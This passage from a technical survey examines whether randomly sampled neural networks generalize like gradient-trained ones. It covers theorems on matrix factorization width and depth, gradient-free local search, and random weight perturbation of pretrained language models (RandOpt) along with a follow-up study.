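None of the guarantees for random interpolators compares them with networks trained by gradient descent, but Alexander and colleagues prove such a result for matrix factorization, a simple model that theorists often use in place of a neural network. They show that guess-and-check gets worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. By contrast, Peleg and Hein had found that on images, width made no difference to guess-and-check and greater depth made it worse.

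### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and rank two if they are all combinations of two rows. Low rank makes it possible to fill in missing entries. For example, if a rank-one 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 2) and its second row starts with 3, the second row must be three times the first, so the missing entry is 6.

The general task, low-rank matrix sensing, is to recover an unknown target matrix W* from n measurements. Each measurement uses a known matrix A of the same shape and gives the number

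y = ⟨A, W*⟩ = the sum of (each entry of A × the matching entry of W*)

There are fewer measurements than matrix entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the data, and only a preference for low rank can single out the right one.

Matrix factorization looks for the answer in the form

W = W_d σ(W_(d−1) … σ(W_1))

where d is the depth, σ is an activation function applied to every entry, and the weight matrices W_1 to W_d have an inner dimension k, the width. Alexander and colleagues always make k large enough for W to have any rank, so the architecture doesn't force the answer to be simple. The link to neural networks is exact. Column j of W is the output of a fully connected network with the same weights when input j is 1 and all the others are 0.

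The training loss is the average squared error on the n measurements, and guess-and-check accepts a draw when this loss is below a threshold. The generalization loss is the average squared error on new measurements at right angles to all the training ones. Ordinary test examples would be easier because they partly repeat the training measurements. For a 5 × 5 matrix with 15 measurements, a random new measurement has on average 60 percent of its squared length in directions already measured. A network that fits the data exactly makes no error on that part, even if it is no better than chance on the rest.

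### Why width hurts random sampling

The width theorem concerns activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh, sine or no activation at all (the linear case). The weights must be independent draws from a symmetric distribution with mean zero, such as a Gaussian or a uniform one, with Kaiming scaling. For any fixed training threshold ε and any target level a,

P(generalization loss < a, given training loss < ε) − P(generalization loss < a) → 0

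as k grows. A network that guess-and-check accepts is then no more likely to generalize well than a single random draw made without looking at the data. With Gaussian weights, the advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

In a two-layer linear factorization of width k, each entry of W is a sum of k random products, so by a version of the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as k grows. The entries of a narrow factorization depend on each other because they share weights, but this dependence fades with width. The resulting matrix of independent Gaussian entries has no preferred direction, and its values along orthogonal measurements are independent. Fitting the training data therefore gives no information about the directions that the generalization loss measures.

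Suppose the target is a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one with no zeros, and guess-and-check has to match only the signs of three entries. The product of the target's four entries is positive, so these three signs determine the fourth. One draw in eight passes, whatever the width and depth. For linear factorizations with Gaussian weights, one can calculate how often the accepted draws also get the fourth sign right.

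| Width | Depth | Accepted draws with the right fourth sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 52.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 76.4% |
| 2 | 5 | 87.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 96.5% |

At width 100, the accepted draws perform close to chance. This doesn't contradict the narrow-teacher guarantees, because those require more examples as the network widens, and here the number of measurements is fixed.

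For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues (2023) about two-layer linear factorizations. The theorem assumes that the measurements have a restricted isometry property, which means that for every matrix of sufficiently low rank, the total squared size of its measurements is close to the squared size of the matrix. Enough random Gaussian measurements usually have this property. Gradient descent with small steps and very small starting weights then reaches a low generalization loss, and its chance of failing falls exponentially with width. Alexander and colleagues call this the first canonical case in which guess-and-check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

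The two theorems assume different weight distributions, however. The gradient descent theorem requires starting weights whose variance shrinks roughly as k^(−13.5), a factor of 10^(−27) at width 100, while the width theorem assumes a fixed variance before Kaiming scaling. If guess-and-check drew from the tiny starting weights, only draws with unusually large weights could fit the data, and the most likely of these would have the smallest total squared weight. In a two-layer linear factorization, keeping that total small favours low-rank matrices, so guess-and-check would probably recover the target too, though only after an enormous number of draws. The width theorem doesn't exclude this, because its error bound depends on the variance. It establishes that random sampling fails in wide factorizations with ordinary weights, but not that it fails under every prior.

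The theorem also fixes the training threshold before the width grows, so it leaves open whether a strict enough threshold could let guess-and-check generalize at every width. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only for a two-layer linear factorization of a square matrix with Gaussian weights and an all-zero target.

### Why depth helps

The depth theorem has stronger assumptions. The activation is linear, the target has rank one and a norm of 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the restricted isometry property holds for matrices up to rank two. The prior is Gaussian, but after each draw the weights are rescaled so that their product also has a norm of exactly 1. Under these conditions,

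P(generalization loss ≥ c × ε, given training loss < ε) = O(1/d)

where c depends only on how closely the measurements preserve size. As the network gets deeper, nearly every accepted draw has a generalization loss in proportion to the training threshold, so a stricter threshold gives a more accurate answer.

The proof combines these steps.

1. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. The gap between the strongest direction and the next grows exponentially with depth, so the product is close to rank one except with a probability of order 1/d.
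2. If the product has rank one and the target has rank one, their difference has rank at most two. The restricted isometry property covers that difference, so two such matrices with nearly equal measurements must be nearly equal themselves.
3. The chance of accepting a draw doesn't vanish as depth grows. A finite number of small balls covers all the rank-one matrices of norm 1, and by symmetry a deep random product is equally likely to land near any of them, including the target.
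4. Bad accepted draws can come only from the products that are not close to rank one. Dividing their probability, of order 1/d, by an acceptance probability that stays above a fixed level gives the result.

In effect, depth gives the product the target's main property in advance, and rescaling gives it the target's norm of 1.

The constants in the depth theorem depend on the width, and those in the width theorem depend on the depth. A standard formula for products of Gaussian matrices illustrates the tradeoff. In the long run, each added layer multiplies the ratio of the strongest stretching to the second-strongest by about 2 at width 2, 1.15 at width 5 and only 1.005 at width 100. A tenfold increase therefore takes about 3 layers at width 2, 16 at width 5 and 450 at width 100. The depth needed grows roughly in proportion to the width, which fits the conclusion by Alexander and colleagues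 that the volume hypothesis holds when depth is large compared with width and fails in the opposite case.

### The matrix experiments

To test the theorems, Alexander and colleagues ran guess-and-check and gradient descent on 5 × 5 targets of rank one, with 15 random measurements. These targets have nine degrees of freedom, so the measurements contain enough information for a method that looks for low rank. They used linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU activations. Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size instead of replacing them with zero. They ran eight trials of each setting, with different random seeds.

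In the width experiments, the factorizations had two layers and guess-and-check made 100 million draws per trial. Its generalization loss rose with width until it matched that of a draw made without using the data, while gradient descent did well at every width. Such a draw is a poor standard, because with the linear activation its expected loss is about 0.24, whereas a matrix of zeros gives about 0.04.

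The depth experiments used networks of width 5 with up to ten layers, and guess-and-check made a billion draws per trial. The loss of guess-and-check fell as layers were added and approached that of gradient descent.

Both trends also appeared with Leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers, although gradient descent did less well with it in the width experiments. ReLU was impractical because it set so many matrix entries to zero that almost no draws fitted. Both trends also held with a uniform prior, with rank-two targets and 22 measurements, and with measurements that each reveal a single entry. The depth trend also held without the rescaling to norm 1. On the rank-two targets, however, gradient descent did worse in deeper factorizations because it tended to find matrices of lower rank than the target.

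The acceptance thresholds were loose, especially in the width experiments, which accepted any draw with a training loss below 0.02. A matrix of zeros has a loss of about 0.04 on average. With 15 measurements, halving the threshold makes accepted draws about 180 times rarer, so sampling much closer fits was impractical. The depth experiments used a stricter threshold of 0.0035. The width results agree with the theorem, but the loose threshold makes them weak evidence about how well nearly exact fits would generalize at moderate widths.

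### Four different findings

The table compares what the four main studies found when they enlarged networks sampled at random.

| Study | Networks and task | Measure | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | LeNet, two classes of images | Test accuracy at equal normalized loss | Better | — |
| Peleg and Hein | LeNet, MLP and ResNet, two classes of images | Average test accuracy | Almost no change | Worse |
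| Pakman and colleagues | Binary convolutional networks, ten classes of images | Test accuracy with the most volume | Better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Loss on unmeasured directions | Worse, down to chance | Better |

The effects also differ much in size. Pakman and colleagues doubled one layer and gained 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points on MNIST, and between −0.1 and 1.7 points on Fashion-MNIST. They call the improvement consistent, but they show the variation in their estimates between runs for only one of the 18 cases. The nearly flat curves that Peleg and Hein found are compatible with a gain of a point or two, but not with a fall to chance level.

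### Explanations that researchers have tested

Chiang and colleagues disagree with Peleg and Hein about width because of the choice of normalized loss. This is the only conflict in the table that an experiment has directly resolved.

The shape of the weight prior probably explains little. Alexander and colleagues got the same trends with Gaussian and uniform weights, and Peleg and Hein found that random interpolators had similar accuracy under both. The scaling of weights with width can't explain the image results, because scale barely affects the labels that random ReLU networks give. In matrix factorization, scale does affect which draws fit, so it could matter there.

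The number of training examples doesn't account for the difference in the effect of width. On MNIST, Pakman and colleagues found a gain of 2.4 points with 30 images and 2.1 points with both 300 and 600. The effect of depth did change with the amount of data. In their results, the extra layer helped with 30 images, by 1.0 point on MNIST and 0.7 on Fashion-MNIST, and hurt with 600, by 2.1 and 1.7 points. Peleg and Hein speculated that deeper random networks would generalize well given enough data, but could not check this by direct sampling. The depth results count only weakly against that speculation, because the differences are small and come from adding a single small layer.

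### Explanations that are still conjecture

Pakman and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Peleg and Hein's because of the particular networks and datasets, but they didn't test this. One possible cause is that Peleg and Hein widened every layer in proportion, while Pakman and colleagues widened only the fully connected layer. The two studies also used different numbers of classes and different types of weights.

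Binary weights are an unlikely reason for the conflict with the width theorem. The proof in Alexander and colleagues' appendix requires only symmetric weights with mean zero and finite moments, and an activation that doesn't turn all of them into zero. Weights of +1 and −1 meet these conditions, so wide binary factorizations with a linear or tanh activation would also fall to chance. Binary weights could still harm narrow image networks in a way that extra width corrects.

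A more promising explanation for the effect of width is the similarity between inputs. In matrix factorization, each column of W corresponds to its own input, and these inputs have nothing in common. With a linear or tanh activation, a very wide random network gives independent outputs for them. Images do overlap. For an infinitely wide linear network, the chance that a random draw gives two inputs the same label is

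1 − (angle between the inputs) / 180°

A wide random network gives two unrelated inputs, which are at 90 degrees, the same label half the time. It gives two images at 37 degrees the same label about 80 percent of the time, and widening the network further doesn't lower that rate. A wide random network that fits a few images of a digit should therefore often label similar images correctly, which would explain why accuracy levelled off in the image experiments instead of falling to chance. None of the four studies tested this explanation. One way to test it would be to run the matrix experiments with overlapping inputs.

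The target's structure might likewise explain the effect of depth. As a linear network gets deeper, the product of its weight matrices approaches rank one, and in the depth theorem the target has rank one. Random ReLU networks also compute a narrower range of functions as they get deeper, but they increasingly give every image the same label, which suits a two-class task badly. In very wide ReLU networks without bias terms, two unrelated inputs get different labels in about 40 percent of draws with one hidden layer and 26 percent with four.

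That would lower the acceptance probability with depth, as Peleg and Hein observed, but they read the drop as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. If depth pushes networks towards constant labels, more of the rejected networks should label every training image alike, whereas if it makes functions more complex, they should get the images wrong in more varied ways. Recording the rejected networks' labels would distinguish between the two explanations with almost no extra computation, since guess-and-check already computes these labels.

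## Gradient-free search on larger models

Direct guess-and-check has worked on at most 128 images of two digits that are easy to tell apart. To train larger networks on more data without gradients, researchers replace independent draws with local search. They keep the best network found so far, change it slightly at random, and accept the change only if the loss falls. Each success builds on the earlier ones, so local search needs far fewer tries but gives weaker evidence about volume in weight space.

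### Why local search does not measure volume

Suppose good interpolating networks occupy 1 percent of the volume of weight space, poor ones occupy 9 percent, and the rest don't fit the data. Guess-and-check then returns a good network 10 percent of the time. But if the loss slopes down towards the good networks from 80 percent of starting points, local search returns one about 80 percent of the time. The success rate of local search depends on how much of the space leads downhill to good networks, which can differ greatly from how much they occupy.

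Local search also follows the gradient without calculating it. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let each proposal add independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation s to every weight. The loss changes by roughly the product of g and the proposed step, so about half of the proposals lower it. If the search accepts only those, its average move per proposal is

−(s / √(2π)) × g / ‖g‖ ≈ −0.4 × s × g / ‖g‖

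which is the direction of gradient descent. The sideways parts of the accepted steps cancel out on average. A search that changes one weight at a time, trying both directions, moves each weight against the sign of its own derivative. One pass through all the weights therefore resembles a gradient step that uses only the signs. With large steps the approximation fails, but the search still prefers whatever lies downhill from its starting point.

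Teney and colleagues attribute the success of guess-and-check to the uniform sampling of weight space, so their explanation doesn't carry over to local search.

### Pattern Search and Random Greedy

Chiang and colleagues used two local search methods to train on more than the 32 images in their guess-and-check runs. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, while Random Greedy tries random points near the best solution so far. They ran both on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 training images.

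Chiang and colleagues also ran Pattern Search with a ResNet-12, a 12-layer residual network, on CIFAR-FS and mini-ImageNet. These photograph collections are used to test how well a network learns classes from a few examples, in this case five per class. In both sets of experiments, they found that the searches reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

This result counts against explanations of generalization that depend on calculating a gradient. It doesn't separate architectural bias from a preference shared by SGD and local search, which both move downhill from a random start. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that these experiments do not "directly support the volume hypothesis". They included the experiments to try at least some larger training sets, and left whether a volume bias exists there to future work.

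### A random search that trains deeper networks

In *RSO*, Tripathi and Singh (2020) ran an earlier search of this kind on the full training sets. They started from ordinary random weights and went through the network one weight at a time. For each weight, they drew a Gaussian change and computed the loss on 5,000 training images with the change added, with it subtracted, and with the weight left alone. They kept whichever gave the lowest loss.

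On MNIST, gradient-free search reached 99.12 percent test accuracy with a network of six convolutional layers, against 99.27 percent for SGD. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose with depth, from 56.30 percent with three layers to 68.48 percent with five and 81.80 percent with ten, against 82.94 percent for SGD with tuned settings. Peleg and Hein found that the accuracy of guess-and-check fell with depth, though they used far fewer images and different networks.

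The MNIST network has only about 12,000 weights for 60,000 training images, so the question of why overparameterized networks generalize hardly applies to it. The search tried about 600,000 changes, which took about 1.8 million evaluations of the loss, whereas SGD with the same batch size reached 99.12 percent in fewer than 600 steps.

Changing all the weights at once worked much worse. That version reached 94.49 percent on MNIST after 600,000 steps, and its early results on CIFAR-10 were not promising. In a space of 12,000 dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1 percent of its length along the gradient. The rest of the step does not lower the loss to first order, and can easily raise it if the step is large.

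### Random guessing around a pretrained language model

In *Neural Thickets* (March 2026), Gan and Isola revived random guessing for language models with billions of weights. Developers pretrain such a model by gradient descent on large amounts of text, then adapt it to particular tasks in a stage called post-training. Gan and Isola replaced post-training with a method they call RandOpt. They present it as a reply to Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, who had taken the success of guessing as a sign that a benchmark was too easy.

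RandOpt works as follows.

1. Start with the pretrained weights θ.
2. Make N copies, usually 5,000, and add independent Gaussian noise to every weight of each copy. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
3. Score each copy on 200 examples of the task.
4. Keep the K copies with the highest scores, usually 50.
5. Give every new question to all K copies and return the most common answer.

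Each copy is drawn independently, without using the scores of the others, as in guess-and-check. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) contrasts this with evolution strategies (ES), which also score Gaussian perturbations but combine all the scores to estimate the gradient and update the weights.

Gan and Isola tested six models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on seven tasks. Four of the tasks are mathematical, including Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The other three are writing short Python programs (MBPP), putting the sentences of a story in order (ROCStories) and classifying chemical reactions (USPTO).

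The baselines included PPO and GRPO, two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training compute as RandOpt. RandOpt was more accurate than both in 30 of the 42 model-task combinations. These are some of the results, in percent.

| Model and task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 54.1 |
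| Qwen2.5 3B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| OLMo3 7B Instruct, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| OLMo3 7B Instruct, chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| OLMo3 7B base model, Python programs | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 63.6 |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it takes a vote of 50 answers, while the PPO and GRPO models give one each. On Countdown with OLMo3 7B Instruct, voting raised both gradient methods to about 79 percent, much closer to RandOpt's 85.0. RandOpt's best single copy, without a vote, did substantially worse than 50 copies but still better than the original model. The Llama result also suggests the gradient methods ran under poor conditions, since hundreds of training steps did not improve the model, while ES reached 60.3 percent.

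Some of the gain came from formatting. With Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, 19.0 percent of test questions became correct because the answer now had the required format, and 12.3 percent because the model now solved the problem. Gan and Isola found that much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

### How the density grows with model size

Gan and Isola explain RandOpt's success by the number of useful models near the pretrained weights. They define the solution density as

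δ(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

where ε is Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.005, and m is the required improvement. They estimated it for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and it rose with model size for several values of m. Among 500 perturbed copies of each model, the share that did at least as well as the original rose from 0 to 64 percent on GSM8K and from 8 to 60 percent on Countdown.

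Robustness could account for part of that rise. If noise of this size hardly changes a large model, about half of its copies will score slightly above the original even if none is better at the task. The density of copies with larger improvements, such as 5 percentage points, is therefore better evidence, and it also rose with model size. Copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others, which Gan and Isola take as evidence that they are specialists.

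### Why this still depends on an optimizer

RandOpt's post-training uses no gradients, but it samples from a narrow Gaussian centred on θ, the pretrained weights that gradient descent produced. This Gaussian corresponds to the weight prior in guess-and-check. Under a uniform prior on [-1, 1], the chance that one draw puts all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model within 0.003 of their pretrained values is about 1 in 10^(18 billion). Pretraining found this neighbourhood, and any implicit bias of its optimizer is already in θ.

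Gan and Isola removed this help by applying RandOpt to models without pretraining, which scored near zero on Countdown at every size. RandOpt also failed to improve a small pretrained model, GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. They conclude that finding a good starting point may still require structured search. However, the failure without pretraining is not evidence against the volume hypothesis. A few thousand draws would almost certainly contain no model that solves the task, so they had no random interpolator whose generalization they could measure.

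They reproduced the pattern with a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, testing 1,000 perturbations of its weights on straight lines. Without pretraining, none of the perturbed networks continued the line well. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some did. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, and the perturbed copies did not improve on it. So whether there are useful alternatives near the original network depends on both pretraining and the variety of the pretraining data.

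### Whether the gains come from nearby weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, published in October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues question whether RandOpt's gains have much to do with weight space. They replicated the large gains, then perturbed less of the model. On Countdown, RandOpt raised OLMo3 7B Instruct's score from 66.6 to 90.8 percent. Perturbing only one component of the model's first block recovered at least 85 percent of the gain.

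Dufour and colleagues then left every weight unchanged and instead added random numbers to the model's logits. A logit is the score a language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and under the simplest rule the model outputs the token with the highest score. They drew one number per token for each copy and used it at every step and for every question, so a copy might persistently favour "thus" over "so". They selected copies and took votes as in RandOpt.

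On MATH-500, this raised OLMo3's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent with 1,000 draws. Perturbing the weights gave 74.7 percent with the same number of draws and 80.7 percent with 5,000. With 5,000 draws each, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was significantly better in three of the remaining six.

In strong models, ordinary voting may explain most of the gain from perturbing the weights. Dufour and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly from the original OLMo3 model and took the most common one. This scored 92.1 percent on Countdown, about the same as perturbing the weights. Gan and Isola had measured only 66.8 percent for majority voting with that model, so the evidence for specialists near the pretrained weights depends heavily on how well researchers run this baseline. In weaker models, selecting perturbed copies by their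 scores still helped, because it removed unreliable copies before the vote.

Voting, which can reduce errors by itself, also separates RandOpt from guess-and-check, where a single accepted network makes the predictions.

The results still show that a large pretrained model keeps most of its abilities under small random changes to its weights, and that its answers vary enough for selection and voting to be useful. To a first approximation, a small change in the weights acts by shifting the logits, so adding noise to either the weights or the logits has similar effects. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that there are also real specialists near the pretrained weights. But even if there were many, they would describe only one region of weight space, while the volume hypothesis concerns all the regions that fit the data.

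### Transformers, language and changed conditions

Nobody appears to have published a test of independent weight sampling that required a transformer to fit its training data, used language data, or drew its test examples from a different distribution than its training examples. Guessing already takes too many tries for most image tasks, and text requires far more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, matching just 20 tokens by chance would take about 10^94 tries.

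Some results come close. Yang and colleagues included language modelling in their molecular-dynamics study, and Teney and colleagues drew random weights for GPT-2 without fitting them to any text. Dufour and colleagues perturbed pretrained image models and tested them on new kinds of images, including overhead images of the Earth. Random changes to the class scores, combined with selection and voting, improved accuracy substantially, while perturbing all the weights added little. These models, too, had learned their features by gradient descent.

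The theorems don't fill the gap. Madhow and Wang's theorems cover ReLU networks, and Alexander and colleagues say it is an open question whether the volume hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks.

Greater computing power would not be enough to extend the original test to language models, because pretraining differs from it in two basic ways. The first is that pretraining does not end in interpolation. The same opening words can have many continuations, so a model that sees only those words cannot predict every next token with certainty. A rule that accepts only perfect networks would then reject all of them. One could instead weight each network by its loss, giving it a probability proportional to

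prior(w) × exp(−β × n × L(w))

where L is the average loss on n examples and β sets how strongly the rule penalizes errors. Madhow and Wang cite work by Dziugaite and Roy (2025) on networks drawn from loss-based distributions of this kind. The volume hypothesis would then have to be about typical networks at a given loss, as in the studies by Zhang and by Yang and colleagues.

The other difference is that developers often train on most of the pretraining text only once or a few times. The first time a model is trained on a passage, its loss on that passage already measures how well it predicts new text. A model that fits the training data is therefore unlikely to fail on other text from the same sources, which is the case that guess-and-check was designed to investigate. Random sampling cannot answer the harder question for pretraining, which is how the optimizer reaches a low loss at all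 with the available computation.

The choice between solutions that fit equally well still matters when conditions change after training. With guess-and-check, researchers can infer expected accuracy from the number of guesses only for examples from the same source as the training set. They would have to test the accepted networks directly on examples from the new conditions.

Post-training on a small set of examples is a more practical setting for this test, because a model can fit such a set completely. An experiment could draw single models from a narrow distribution around pretrained weights, keep those that answer every example correctly, and compare them on changed tasks with models trained by SGD on the same examples. To keep the number of draws manageable, the set would have to be very small or contain examples that the pretrained model already nearly gets right. The experiment would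 show what the optimizer adds during post-training, but it would not measure what pretraining contributes.
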